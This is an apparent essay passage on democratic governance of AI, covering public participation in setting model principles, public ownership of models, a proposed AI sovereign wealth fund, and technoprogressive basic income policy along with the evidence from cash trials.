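His first objection is about legitimacy. People can demand a democratic justification from an institution that coerces them, pervades their lives or organises cooperation among them, as a state does. Himmelreich thinks AI does none of these things by itself. When AI becomes part of something that does, such as a tax system, laws and regulators already cover it, so new forms of participation would be redundant. He also argues that participation takes time and money, which leads to new injustices, and that it is morally short-sighted, because a process that follows public concern will miss whatever the public overlooks. Finally,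 he thinks it is the wrong remedy for the injustices that make people ask for it. If a program rejects job applicants because of their race, for example, they need an enforced discrimination law more than a seat on a design panel.

Himmelreich would instead make government agencies and officials more democratic. Elected bodies and regulators would settle broad questions, such as how accurate a system must be, and experts would settle detailed ones, such as which data to train it on.

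The objection that participation takes too much work is a strong one, because no society could repeat UTOPIA's years of work for every AI product. Siddarth, on the other side of the argument, concedes in *Four Approaches to Democratizing AI* that people who put participation first tend to sacrifice progress. But the work involved is a reason to choose carefully which decisions to open to participation. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, think democratic control is most valuable for decisions that affect society as a whole, and propose a series of levels by which an organisation can judge how far it has moved towards such control.

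The claim that AI does not pervade people's lives was more plausible in January 2022, ten months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A deeper problem with dividing broad questions from detailed ones is that the details also involve political choices. A town may decide that its residents should share local solar power fairly. The engineers who write the software for charging electric cars must then choose between using the power most efficiently and letting drivers charge when they need to. A nurse who works nights might be worse off under one version but not the other, and the town's decision did not settle which to build.

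A better agency is also not a real alternative to participation, because participation can improve an agency. AIDS activists improved the FDA, an existing agency of the kind Himmelreich prefers, by sitting on committees and arguing about the details of trials. *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues, 2025) argues that eight plausible sceptical arguments rest on misconceptions. It accepts that democratisation may have drawbacks, so the disagreement with sceptics is partly about which decisions are worth democratising despite the drawbacks.

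### A constitution from a thousand Americans

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, began the best-documented attempt to let the public shape a language model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes how they gathered principles for a chatbot from the public and trained a model on them.

A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region, though the company's data did not allow matching by race. The researchers left out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. Participants used Polis, the tool from vTaiwan's Uber consultation, to vote on statements about how a chatbot should behave. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start, and participants could add their own after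 30 votes.

Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and ideas that this kind of training cannot implement, such as having the AI report crimes. That left 275 statements.

Polis sorted the participants into two groups by their votes. The researchers then scored each statement by estimating the share of each group that agreed with it and multiplying the two shares. A statement supported by 90% of one group and 80% of the other scored 0.72. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, the number in Anthropic's own list of principles, which put the cut-off at 0.723.

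*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. Multiplying the shares is meant to prevent that, since a statement that one group dislikes gets a low score however popular it is with the other. But this protects only the groups that the software finds, and here it found two. Members of a small religious minority would probably be split between them and could lose every vote that mattered to them. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley warns more generally that "democratic" can mean finding out what the majority values and pressing everyone else to go along.

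Next, the team merged similar statements and turned them into instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They then trained a model on these principles using Constitutional AI, the method Anthropic already used with its own list. In this method, a model revises its answers to fit the principles, then compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits a principle. Developers use these choices for further training. The researchers trained a second model the same way on Anthropic's principles, so that any difference between the two would come from the lists.

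About half of the ideas on the public's list also appeared on Anthropic's. The public put more weight on objectivity and on making answers easy to understand and suitable for disabled people. It also tended to describe what chatbots should do, while Anthropic's list included more about what they should avoid.

| | Public's principles | Anthropic's principles |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge test | 72.3% | 72.4% |
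| School mathematics test | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Social stereotypes | Less biased on all nine measures | More biased on all nine |
| Political leaning | No measurable difference | No measurable difference |
| Helpfulness, judged by people | About equal | About equal |
| Harmlessness, judged by people | Slightly worse | Slightly better |

The difference in harmlessness was barely statistically significant, equivalent to raters preferring Anthropic's version in about 53 comparisons out of 100. The models differed more in how they responded. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was fake, the model with the public's principles explained why scientists think it was real, while the other refused to answer. But the public's model declined to answer political questions more often.

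The experiment shows that ordinary people can supply workable principles without making a model less capable, but not that the model obeys them. Huang and colleagues had no way to measure this, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how far such a model follows any particular principle. In its own tests, *C3AI* found that models learned prohibitions better than positive instructions. The public preferred positive instructions, so its list may be harder to teach.

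The selection method also avoided the hardest political questions. It kept statements that both groups liked, which excluded the issues that divided them, and the researchers left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. People mostly agree that a chatbot should be honest and respectful, but they disagree about when honesty is disrespectful, and a method that keeps only points of agreement gives developers no guidance on those cases.

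### Who writes the principles now

Anthropic did not put the public's model on sale. When it launched Claude 3 in March 2024, it announced that it had added one principle from the exercise, on respect for the rights of disabled people, to Claude's list. In January 2026 it replaced the list with a much longer constitution. Its staff wrote the new text, with the philosopher Amanda Askell as the main author. They sought comments from outside experts but held no public vote. Google's staff likewise write the guidelines for Gemini.

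In 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to try out democratic ways of setting rules for AI. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) lists this programme alongside similar ones from that year, including a forum on generative AI that Meta announced. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reported a consultation on the Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible answers to a series of sensitive requests. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time.

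That figure probably overstates support for the rules. If it measures agreement about which of two answers is better, guessing would produce 50%. OpenAI also admits that the model doing the ranking had already learned from human preferences. Participants had to read English, saw only requests that the company had picked, and never judged the changes that OpenAI drew from their answers. After an internal review, the company adopted some of those changes, put off others and rejected the rest.

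According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can propose a change and dozens have written parts of the text, but a group drawn from several departments approves each update. Public feedback is one of several things OpenAI considers, and it counts for less on rules higher in the hierarchy, which the company is less willing to change. There is a good argument for this when a rule prevents a model from helping to build a bomb, because the people who could be harmed were not among those surveyed.

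OpenAI deserves credit for publishing both its rules and the consultation data, so outsiders can see where they differ. But the consultation was not deliberative, because participants gave their opinions separately and did not meet, question experts or try to persuade one another. *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* (Reber, 2025) calls such exercises an engineers' democracy that offers improved surveys. Since 2024, the Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues have repeatedly polled about 1,000 people in dozens of countries about AI, and participants also vote on one another's answers. AI laboratories can choose whether to use the findings.

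Citizens' assemblies provide deliberation, but few have dealt with AI. Reber notes that they are mostly European and mostly about climate. In early 2024, while Belgium held the presidency of the Council of the European Union, its government brought together 60 randomly chosen residents for three weekends to discuss AI. They had time to learn and argue, as the Danish panels had. But EU negotiators had already settled the main terms of the AI Act in December 2023, so the panel could influence only what came afterwards.

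### Can a consulted public bind a company?

From 2009, Facebook let users vote on changes to its rules and promised to follow the result if 30% of active users took part. In December 2012, about 670,000 people voted, and 88% of them opposed the company's proposals, which included abolishing the votes. Turnout was far below the required 30%, roughly 300 million users, so Facebook abolished the votes.

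Its successor, Meta, later had more success with a narrower commitment. Since 2020 an Oversight Board of outside experts has been able to order the company to restore or remove particular posts. The board can only advise on general policy, which Meta still decides. When Meta ended its American fact-checking programme in January 2025, the board complained that the company had announced the changes hastily.

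OpenAI and Anthropic have given some power to people other than their shareholders. A non-profit foundation appoints OpenAI's board, and Anthropic set up a trust that can choose a majority of its directors. These bodies could overrule investors, but their members choose their own successors, so the public has no direct control over them.

A company could commit by contract to follow a citizens' panel's decisions, but no leading laboratory has done so for its model's principles. Managers have reasons to refuse, since the panel would not bear the losses from a bad decision. They also face little internal pressure. In a study of commercial AI laboratories summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the few advocates of public participation often worked in isolation on separate teams. Law would bind companies more dependably. A legislature could require a laboratory to adopt a panel's recommendations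 or explain publicly why it had not, or it could give the laboratory's employees or users a right of refusal like that of a German works council.

### Public models and public computers

If the public can't bind a private company, it could own a model instead. The most complete example is Apertus, which two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released in September 2025. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on text in more than 1,000 languages. The developers published the weights, the code and the means to reconstruct the training data. They also left out material from websites whose owners had objected to AI training, including material collected before the objection.

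| Project | Resources | What they pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus, Switzerland | About 6 million chip-hours for the larger model | A fully open model |
| OpenEuroLLM, European Union | €37 million | Open models for European languages |
| Isambard-AI, United Kingdom | £225 million | 5,448 chips for researchers |
| CalCompute, California | No money until the legislature votes for it | A plan for a public computing cluster, due by January 2027 |
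| AI gigafactories, European Union | A €20 billion fund, plus private money | Up to five sites of about 100,000 chips each |

The larger Apertus model would have cost $12–18 million to train at $2–3 per chip-hour, well under 1% of what OpenAI spent on computing for research and development in 2024. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent around $400 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, much of it for data centres. One European gigafactory would have half as many chips as Musk's xAI had at its Memphis site in early 2025.

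Apertus performed about as well in its developers' tests as Meta's Llama 3.1, released more than a year earlier. That was a good result for the money, but a teacher or a small business could have found better models for free. A public laboratory that wanted to stay within a few months of the frontier would have to spend billions every year, or adapt other people's open models, as Singapore does.

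Providing public computers for researchers is a more modest goal. Even if these computers never train a leading model, universities can use them to test commercial models and study questions that do not interest companies. California's CalCompute would serve this purpose, but the 2025 law behind it only requires a consortium to plan the cluster, and even the planning depends on a separate vote to fund it.

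A public model can be easier to check without giving the public more say in how it is made. The Swiss vote on national questions several times a year, but they did not vote on Apertus, their public model. Researchers chose its data, languages and values, much as researchers at a company would have. But anyone who suspects Apertus of favouring a party or a government can search the text it learned from, which outsiders cannot do with ChatGPT.

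Public ownership without such checks may only move control from companies to the government. The BBC has often annoyed the governments that set its funding, but Hungary's public broadcaster became a mouthpiece for Viktor Orbán's government after 2010. An AI model under the direct control of an American president might have to follow that president's idea of neutrality, and Chinese companies already build models to their government's political standard. Fixed terms for directors, long-term funding and open data would make a public model harder to capture, and being able to switch easily to a rival would give users some protection if these safeguards failed.

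### Half the shares

The largest proposal of 2026 would give the public half of the biggest AI companies and leave them running. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, published by Senator Bernie Sanders's office on 18 June, sets out a one-time 50% tax that the companies would pay in shares. According to Fortune (2026), it would apply to AI companies with annual sales above $200 million. Firms such as Google that also have other businesses would have to split off their AI business. A seven-member commission would manage the fund and use the fund's shareholder votes to block harmful decisions. The president would nominate the members from a bipartisan list from Congress, and the Senate would confirm them.

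At June 2026 valuations, the fund would be worth about $7 trillion. Sanders's office suggests a 5% annual dividend, which comes to $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each American. Companies normally pay every shareholder the same dividend per share, so they would have to pay out $700 billion. That is well above what Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together earned in 2025 from all their businesses. The fund could sell shares to make up the difference, but each sale would reduce the public's votes.

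Sanders cites the funds of Norway and Alaska as precedents. Cameron (2026) replies in *Silicon Valley Socialism* that AI companies are very different from the industries that usually finance such funds. Norway's fund turned oil money into small holdings in thousands of companies, and is not allowed to own more than 10% of any of them. The Sanders fund would depend on a single industry. If share prices fell, the fund would shrink, and so would the payments that people had come to rely on. Sanders's office maintains that the companies, not the federal government, would bear the losses, and the government would indeed have put in no cash.

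Conservative critics worry more about control. The Washington Examiner's *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy* describes the commissioners' power as sweeping. The president might also remove them, as Donald Trump did with the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission in March 2025, although Congress had designed that body to be independent. Wilkins and Tucker (2026) argue in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that critics of public stakes in companies overlook their civic benefits. Those benefits would depend on the terms of the stakes.

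Trump has already shown that a government can take shares in a company without taking control. In August 2025 his administration acquired about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel, but it took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. PYMNTS's *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes* (2026) reported that by June 2026 he too was interested in stakes in AI companies. A deal like Intel's would democratise some of the profits of AI but not its governance.

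Sanders wants Americans to own shares in AI companies and argues that they must be able to slow AI down. These aims may conflict, because slowing AI down would probably reduce the value of the shares. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that the government would have an incentive never to let the companies fail. Voters would have the same incentive. Alaskans have received an annual payment from their state's oil fund since 1982, and in 2018 Mike Dunleavy won the governorship after promising to increase it.

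## What do technoprogressives propose, and would it work?

Alaska's dividend is a small version of the basic income, paid to everybody without conditions, that technoprogressives have demanded for twenty years. Carrico put a basic income first in the programme of 2005, and Hughes kept it in his address of 2026, though much of the rest of the programme had changed by then.

### From three campaigns to a "Stack"

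In the 2005 essay on Amor Mundi, Carrico proposed campaigns for a basic income, universal health care and a democratic world government. Carrico defended the basic income mainly as protection against employers, since workers who could afford to leave could complain about abuse or bargain for better terms. The health campaign included a grant that people could choose to spend on altering their bodies or minds. Carrico thought world government was necessary because problems such as damage to the biosphere cross national borders. In another version of the essay, *Technoprogressivism Beyond Technophilia and Technophobia*, Carrico suggested that campaigners could start by reforming the United Nations and the International Criminal Court.

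The Technoprogressive Declaration came out of a small meeting at the Transvision conference in Paris in November 2014. Hughes (2014), in *Technoprogressive Declaration*, reported that he drafted it with David Wood of London Futurists, members of the French transhumanist association and a representative of the group Zero State. They kept the guaranteed income and universal health care, reduced world government to "transnational cooperation", and dropped the grant for modification. They added faster drug approval, work on risks to human survival and public research into anti-ageing therapies.

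The drafters also changed the reason for the income. Carrico had wanted it to give people power, but the drafters wanted it because machines would "destroy more jobs than they create". A generous monopolist could replace lost wages, but protecting people from power is harder, because the payer must also be unable to stop the payments.

In his 2026 address, Hughes arranged the programme as a four-tier pyramid, the Technoprogressive Stack, with computing infrastructure at the bottom and individual self-determination at the top. His summary in the IEET's newsletter lists four proposals that fit this order: turning artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work, into a public utility; a universal basic income; the Longevity Dividend; and rights to bodily autonomy.

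| | Carrico, 2005 | Declaration, 2014 | Hughes, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Basic income, so that workers can refuse bad terms | Guaranteed income, because machines destroy jobs | Universal basic income |
| Health | Universal care, and a grant for chosen modification | Universal care, and public research on ageing | Longevity Dividend |
| The body | A right to modify oneself or to refuse | Self-determination, with no line between therapy and enhancement | Bodily autonomy |
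| AI | No separate demand | A cause of job losses | AGI as a public utility |
| World order | Democratic federation | Transnational cooperation | Not a main plank |

Hughes describes the tiers as building on one another, but the upper ones don't depend on the lower ones. Britain set up its National Health Service in 1948 without any computing infrastructure, and Alaska pays its dividend out of oil revenue. A movement that pressed for the rest only after winning public control of AI would wait a long time for policies that other countries already have.

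The full list of policies is much longer. Early in Donald Trump's second term, IEET's *The Technoprogressive Agenda After Fascism* added antitrust cases against technology monopolies, high-speed rail, more housing, and nuclear and fusion power. IEET's *Technoprogressive Policies for the 21st Century* outlines topics from student debt to asteroids and still includes taxes to support a global state. The planned handbook will cover fifty subjects in chapters of about 3,000 words each. Hughes and Matteo MacDermant's template for contributors has space for the problem, the debates, the policies and further reading, but none for what a policy would cost.

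### What the cash trials found

Basic income is the technoprogressive proposal with the best evidence. OpenResearch, a non-profit laboratory that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, helped to fund, ran the largest American trial. From late 2020, it randomly assigned 1,000 people in Texas and Illinois to receive $1,000 a month for three years and 2,000 others to receive $50 a month. Participants were aged 21 to 40, and their household income averaged a little under $30,000 a year, so the larger payment raised it by about 40%.

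Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues found in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024) that recipients worked between one and two hours a week less than the comparison group. Recipients' partners cut their hours by about as much. By the researchers' first estimate, recipients' income from other sources fell by about $1,500 a year. For every dollar OpenResearch paid, the household's other income fell by roughly 21 cents. Recipients spent most of the time they gained on leisure.

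That is a modest reduction, and it counts against the prediction that a basic income would make recipients stop working. But the trial also disappointed supporters. Stress and hunger fell in the first year, but the difference had gone by the second. Blood tests and surveys showed no improvement in physical health, although recipients used more medical care. The researchers found little change in political activity, which Carrico had hoped a basic income would encourage.

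The trial did not support Carrico's main argument either, because recipients did not end up in better jobs. Vivalt and colleagues asked in detail about pay, conditions and flexibility, and could rule out even small improvements. But the trial was a weak test of the argument. An employer who loses one worker in a thousand has no reason to treat the others better, whereas if every worker could afford to leave, bad employers would have to improve their terms or do without staff. Recipients also knew that the money would end after three years, so few could safely have relied on it when quarrelling with a boss.

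Later results are mixed. An American trial called Baby's First Years gave low-income mothers $333 a month from their child's birth, and in 2025 its researchers reported no clear effect on the children's development at age four. A three-year German trial, also published in 2025, gave just over a hundred single people €1,200 a month. They kept working about 40 hours a week on average, saved more and were more satisfied with their lives. Finland gave 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month in 2017 and 2018, and they worked about six more days a year than other unemployed people and felt better. In *Basic Income Is Posthumanist*, Bryson (2025) noted that a colleague was teaching the Finnish experiment as a failure, and thought this too harsh.

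Cash works best for the very poor. In the panel discussion *Why UBI won't save us from AI and what might*, the researcher Caitlin Tulloch said that small, regular payments are very good at helping people eat and get health care. A large share of the world's people are that poor, but few Texans are, which may be one reason why American results are weaker.

### What a trial leaves out

A trial that pays a thousand people cannot change prices, rents or wages, and nobody in the trial pays higher taxes to fund it. Larger programmes provide some of the missing evidence. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted mixture of other states and found that its dividend had no effect on total employment, though more people worked part-time. They think that people spending the dividend created enough jobs to offset any wish to work less. But the dividend is usually only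 $1,000 to $2,000 a year.

Iran provides a bigger test. When it cut fuel and bread subsidies in 2010, it began paying nearly every household cash worth more than a quarter of the median household's income. Djavad Salehi-Isfahani and Mohammad Mostafavi-Dehzooei (2018) found no sign that adults in general worked less as a result. The government then left the payment unchanged through years of high inflation, until it bought very little.

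All these people lived in economies that still needed workers. The Texans and Illinoisans received $1,000 a month on top of their wages. Someone with no wage would have had $12,000 a year, well below the 2025 American poverty line of $15,650 for a person living alone. In an economy that no longer needed workers, it would hardly matter if recipients worked a little less. The important questions would be whether the income was enough and how people spent their time.

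The closest evidence on how people spend their days without work comes from the early 1930s, when the sociologists Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose only factory had closed. The villagers had more free time than ever, but they borrowed about half as many library books as before and became less active in clubs and politics. They were also very poor, so the study cannot separate the effects of idleness from those of poverty. Retired people on good pensions manage much better, but most of them spent decades earning their pensions, and their neighbours respect them for it. Bryson, a computer scientist at the Hertie School in Berlin, similarly argues that employment gives people security partly because others depend on them.

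The Declaration's forecast about jobs also looks premature. Ten years after it said that machines were increasingly destroying more jobs than they created, American employers had over 15 million more people on their payrolls. AI systems that can do office work unaided did not exist for most of that decade, so this record is no guide to their effects. But it does show the danger of justifying a guaranteed income only by a forecast, because voters will lose interest if the forecast comes true late.

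### Who would pay?

Paying $1,000 a month to each of about 267 million American adults would cost $3.2 trillion a year, a little over three-fifths of all federal tax revenue in 2025. The net burden would be smaller, because better-off people would get back part of the tax they paid. A flat tax on all personal income, which totals roughly $26 trillion, would need a rate of about 12% to cover the whole cost. An adult with an income of just under $100,000 would then pay as much as they received, while people with lower incomes would gain and people with higher incomes would lose.

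More than four-fifths of American federal revenue comes from personal income tax and payroll taxes, and wages provide most of both. If machines did most of the work, this revenue would shrink just when more people needed the money. Governments would have to tax the owners of the machines instead, or own a share of the machines. Senator Sanders's proposed sovereign wealth fund would pay out about $350 billion a year at the dividend his office suggests, or roughly a ninth of the cost.

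In the notes to a podcast with MacDermant, London Futurists link to one proposal for a land tax and another for "universal basic capital", which would give everyone assets as well as income. A land tax is attractive because nobody can move land to another country. But the government economist William Larson valued all the land in the lower 48 states at about $23 trillion in 2009. If land yields 5% a year, taxing the entire yield would have raised $1.15 trillion a year. Even if land has doubled in value since then, the tax would fall well short of the cost and wipe out most of the price of people's land.

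A basic income could therefore be funded, but only if several taxes are combined or the economy grows a great deal. In 2025 the IEET proposed starting with a "small but growing" income. This is sensible because a country could see how the payment affects prices and work before anyone depends on it.

It also matters what the income replaces. The IEET presents it as a complement to public services. When Stockton, California, began a trial of $500 a month in 2019, its mayor promised that the payments would add to the existing safety net, according to New America's *A Universal Basic Income Would Set the Terms of a Progressive Agenda*. Libertarians, however, have often wanted a basic income to replace the safety net. Dissent's *The False Promise of Universal Basic Income* calls the idea's appeal across the political spectrum "the bug, not the feature" and warns that it could be a Trojan horse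 for either side. A disabled person whose publicly funded care costs $40,000 a year would be much worse off with $12,000 in cash instead.

### Who could stop the payments?

Carrico's basic income would give workers power because they could threaten to leave employers who need them. In an economy that needs few workers, that threat would give them little power, and whoever makes the payments would hold it instead. Bryson suspects that some transhumanists and accelerationists like basic income because they think most people's efforts aren't worth much. Bryson also points out that anyone who can no longer afford to keep everybody alive "can just cut off the spigot".

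Emad Mostaque, the former head of Stability AI, similarly predicts that the owners of AI will have unprecedented power to resist the necessary taxes, so that people get only enough to keep them quiet (quoted in glia.ca's *Universal Basic Income is an opportunity for the end of Oligarchic Inequity*, 2025). The economist Nancy Folbre, in PERI's *Backing for Universal Basic Income Is Growing*, also sees the balance of power between capital and labour as the main obstacle to a progressive basic income. Elon Musk has promised everyone a "universal high income", but a commentary in Economic Security Project's *In the Media* argues that nothing guarantees the owners of AI would share the abundance.

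A government can easily reduce a payment. In 2016 Alaska's governor, Bill Walker, halved the dividend to help close a budget deficit, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that he was entitled to do so. Iran's government reduced the real value of its payment by letting prices rise. But democratic governments seldom dare to cut old-age pensions, which also go to people who no longer work, because pensioners vote in large numbers and believe they have paid for what they get. A basic income would go to the whole electorate, so voters in a working democracy could probably defend it. They would be much less able to do so if the few companies that paid the taxes that funded it also ran the feeds and chatbots from which voters learned about politics.

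Giving people assets instead of an allowance would protect them better, since governments find it harder to confiscate property than to cut a budget. But when Russia gave nearly every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies in 1992, many people who needed money sold theirs cheaply to those who became the companies' new owners. Giving people shares they could not sell would avoid this.

Carrico seems to have been less worried about dependence than Bryson. In an essay on a world federalist group's website, he listed a basic income, health care and "the magnificent bribe of secularization" as ways to compensate people for political violence. Mumford had coined "magnificent bribe" as a warning. Carrico, however, paired the income with democratic world government, which most of today's technoprogressives give less attention than he did.

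### Longer lives and less work

Slowing ageing would be valuable, because one treatment could delay cancer, heart disease and dementia together. The economist Andrew Scott and two colleagues estimated in 2021 that a treatment which added a year to American life expectancy by slowing ageing would be worth $38 trillion. That figure measures what people would be willing to pay for the extra health, not money that a treasury could collect or spend.

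Nobody has yet shown that a drug slows ageing in people, but there is a good case for public research. Around 2015 American scientists designed a trial of metformin, a cheap diabetes drug, in about 3,000 older people, then spent years seeking funds. Companies have little reason to pay for tests of an old drug that anyone can make. The demand for quicker approval is less convincing, given what happened when the FDA approved AZT for people without symptoms and an Alzheimer's drug on early evidence. Mistakes with a pill against ageing would do more harm, because the people taking it would be healthy and might take it for forty years.

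The Longevity Dividend also fits badly with the rest of the programme. Much of the economic gain from healthier old age comes from people working longer, and the IEET's outline discusses raising the retirement age. If machines do most of the work, those extra years would produce little in wages or taxes. The saving on medical care would remain, but a basic income would have to support people for longer.

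### Catastrophic AI risk

The Declaration had one short paragraph on threats to human survival, which urged technoprogressives to work with existing movements against them. It also called for rights for "all persons, human or not". By October 2026 Hughes was much more cautious about machines. *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans* (Hughes 2026) took up an argument by the bioethicist Nick Agar, who had criticised Hughes in a 2010 book. Agar argued that people have no duty to create beings that might replace or rule them. He thought radically enhanced humans would see their interests as separate from ours and would threaten our independence even if they were kind.

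Hughes still rejects this as an argument against enhancing people. A woman who gets a brain implant for dementia is still someone's daughter and still votes, and people are enhanced one at a time, through medical systems that governments can regulate. But he accepts it as an argument against superintelligent machines, which he thinks are arriving all at once, built for profit and poorly understood even by their makers. He therefore proposes a "conservative immigration policy for machines", under which the democratic state decides whether AI with a will of its own should exist. Machines might gain legal personhood later, as people came to trust them.

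This clearly answers anyone who believes that AI should succeed humanity, but it is harder to reconcile with the rest of the IEET's programme. The 2025 agenda lists AGI, alongside reversing ageing and exploring space, among the "moonshot opportunities" that government policy could speed up. A public utility is also a strange model for something dangerous. Water and electricity companies must serve everyone who asks, whereas governments keep plutonium from almost everybody. An AI system that is both useful and dangerous would need public ownership with strict limits on access, as in a nuclear laboratory.

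A democratic state also could not decide the matter alone. If the American government forbade self-willed AI, a Chinese laboratory could still build it, and an elected government that feared losing a race might be no more careful than a company. In its 2025 agenda, the IEET recognises the need for "new, stronger transnational institutions" for AI risk and bioweapons, and Hughes was due to speak on the moral case for post-nationalism in June 2026. Yet his four planks include nothing on the subject. The programme would be stronger if it returned to Carrico's third campaign, at least as far as a treaty with inspectors.

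### The TESCREAL charge

Some critics think the whole programme has the faults of the movement it came from. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, the AI researcher Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres (2024) traced the race to build AGI to seven overlapping ideologies whose initials spell TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmists want humanity to spread through space and merge with its machines. Effective altruists try to do as much good as possible with their resources, and longtermists give great weight to people who may live in the far future.

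Gebru and Torres argued that these ideologies descend from the eugenics movement of the early twentieth century, whose supporters wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was also president of Britain's Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres thought that the promise of utopia let wealthy people present a concentration of power as a service to humanity, while harm to workers and minorities was neglected. They also argued that researchers should build tools with defined purposes, because nobody can test a system that is supposed to do everything.

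Hughes had already answered an earlier version of the charge in *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* (2023), written with Eli Sennesh, which called it a left-wing conspiracy theory that lumps together philosophies with incompatible principles. In Asterisk, Brennan criticises the label on similar grounds but is fairer to it, and thinks it does pick out assumptions common in Silicon Valley, such as that the future will soon become very strange. Gebru and Torres put both Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marc Andreessen in the bundle, but Yudkowsky, who founded the rationalist community, wants to pause AI research indefinitely, while Andreessen, an investor, thinks delay causes deaths. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who share a belief in elections and disagree about nearly everything else. Brennan thinks Torres wrongly treats everyone who holds one of the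 seven views as holding them all.

The defence refutes the claim that all these people form one movement. Hughes wants to tax the billionaires whom Gebru and Torres criticise, and he now opposes the unrestricted creation of superintelligence. The abstract of his talk in IEET's *What is Technoprogressive Thought?* (2014) already included a plan to counter the "hegemony of billionaires, neoreactionaries, and corporations" among transhumanists.

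Descent from eugenicists doesn't prove much either, since many socialists and liberals of Huxley's generation held eugenic views. The left-wing biologist J. B. S. Haldane, a forerunner of transhumanism, imagined in 1923 a society that grew babies outside the womb from a few superior parents. Whether a programme is eugenicist today depends on whether people are free to refuse it.

By that test, the programme has weakened since 2005. Carrico gave deaf people who valued their deafness the same protection as those who wanted treatment. The Declaration mentioned disabled people only when discussing access to "assistive and curative technologies". The IEET's outline includes headings on a move from banned enhancements to "obligations to enhance", on testing cognitive enhancers on disabled people, and on "moral enhancement" for criminals. These are topics for discussion, not settled policy. But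 a prisoner who must choose between a drug and a longer sentence is not consenting freely, so Carrico's standard would forbid the offer.

Another shared fault is treating forecasts as facts. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know About the Cult*, complains that ideas from these circles now pass for settled truth, above all the idea that AI will transform everything and the rest of us can only adapt. The IEET does "assume rapid, discontinuous advancement" and calls a basic income inevitable. The forecasters have been right about much of what AI can do, but less reliable about what society does with it. Calling a basic income inevitable also seems inconsistent with technoprogressives' denial that technology is an autonomous force.

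### Does social democracy need a new name?

A social democrat might accept most of this programme and see nothing new in it. New America notes that in 1967 the National Welfare Rights Organization, a coalition of American welfare recipients led by black women, demanded a decent income as a right. European countries have had universal health care for decades. Eurozine's *Digital socialism* urges social democrats to go beyond regulating technology companies and campaign for different technological infrastructures, without introducing a new term for this. Carrico largely agreed, describing the priorities of 2005 as "rather familiar" and claiming only that technoprogressives could see new connections among them.

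Hughes thinks ordinary social democrats are too attached to full employment, and few of their parties do campaign for a basic income. But this is a disagreement within social democracy, of a kind its parties have had since the nineteenth century. Hughes once treated attitudes to biotechnology as a separate axis of politics. He gives up much of that claim in the title of a later essay, *Technopolitics is Not Beyond Left and Right After All*.

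Most social democrats would already recognise the technoprogressive programme, except for the public campaign against ageing, the right to enhancement and the prospect of citizenship for machines, which all came from transhumanism. If Hughes leaves these out, the programme hardly needs its own name, but if he features them, he has to answer Gebru and Torres's criticism. In May 2026 he listed some "emerging technoprogressive politicians", including the California congressman Ro Khanna and the congressional candidate Alex Bores. He credited them with supporting basic income and services, progressive taxes, sovereign wealth funds and wider access to AI, but did not mention ageing or enhancement.

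## How does technoprogressivism differ from rejecting AI?

Ro Khanna and Alex Bores want to regulate AI and share out its gains, but other people on the left want much less AI, or none. Journalists often use "anti-AI" for at least four groups who disagree with one another. Some people refuse generative AI because of its effects on workers, artists and the environment. The academic Dan McQuillan and his followers think AI works in an authoritarian way whoever owns it. Campaigners for a pause fear that the most advanced systems will cause a catastrophe. And many residents don't want a data centre near their homes.

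People who protest against "AI" as one thing may help the companies they dislike. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, argue that the word doesn't refer to one coherent thing, and that treating it as a single force reinforces corporate hype. Carrico made a similar point about "technology" in 2005. A law on AI, unlike a protest, needs a definition, because somebody has to decide whether it covers spam filters and cancer screening.

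### Refusing generative AI

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna made the best-known case for rejecting AI in their 2025 book *The AI Con*, which calls AI "a bill of goods you are being sold to line someone's pockets". Bender had argued since 2021 that language models are "stochastic parrots", which string words together by probability without knowing what they mean. Bender and Hanna predict that AI won't take people's jobs but will make those jobs much worse.

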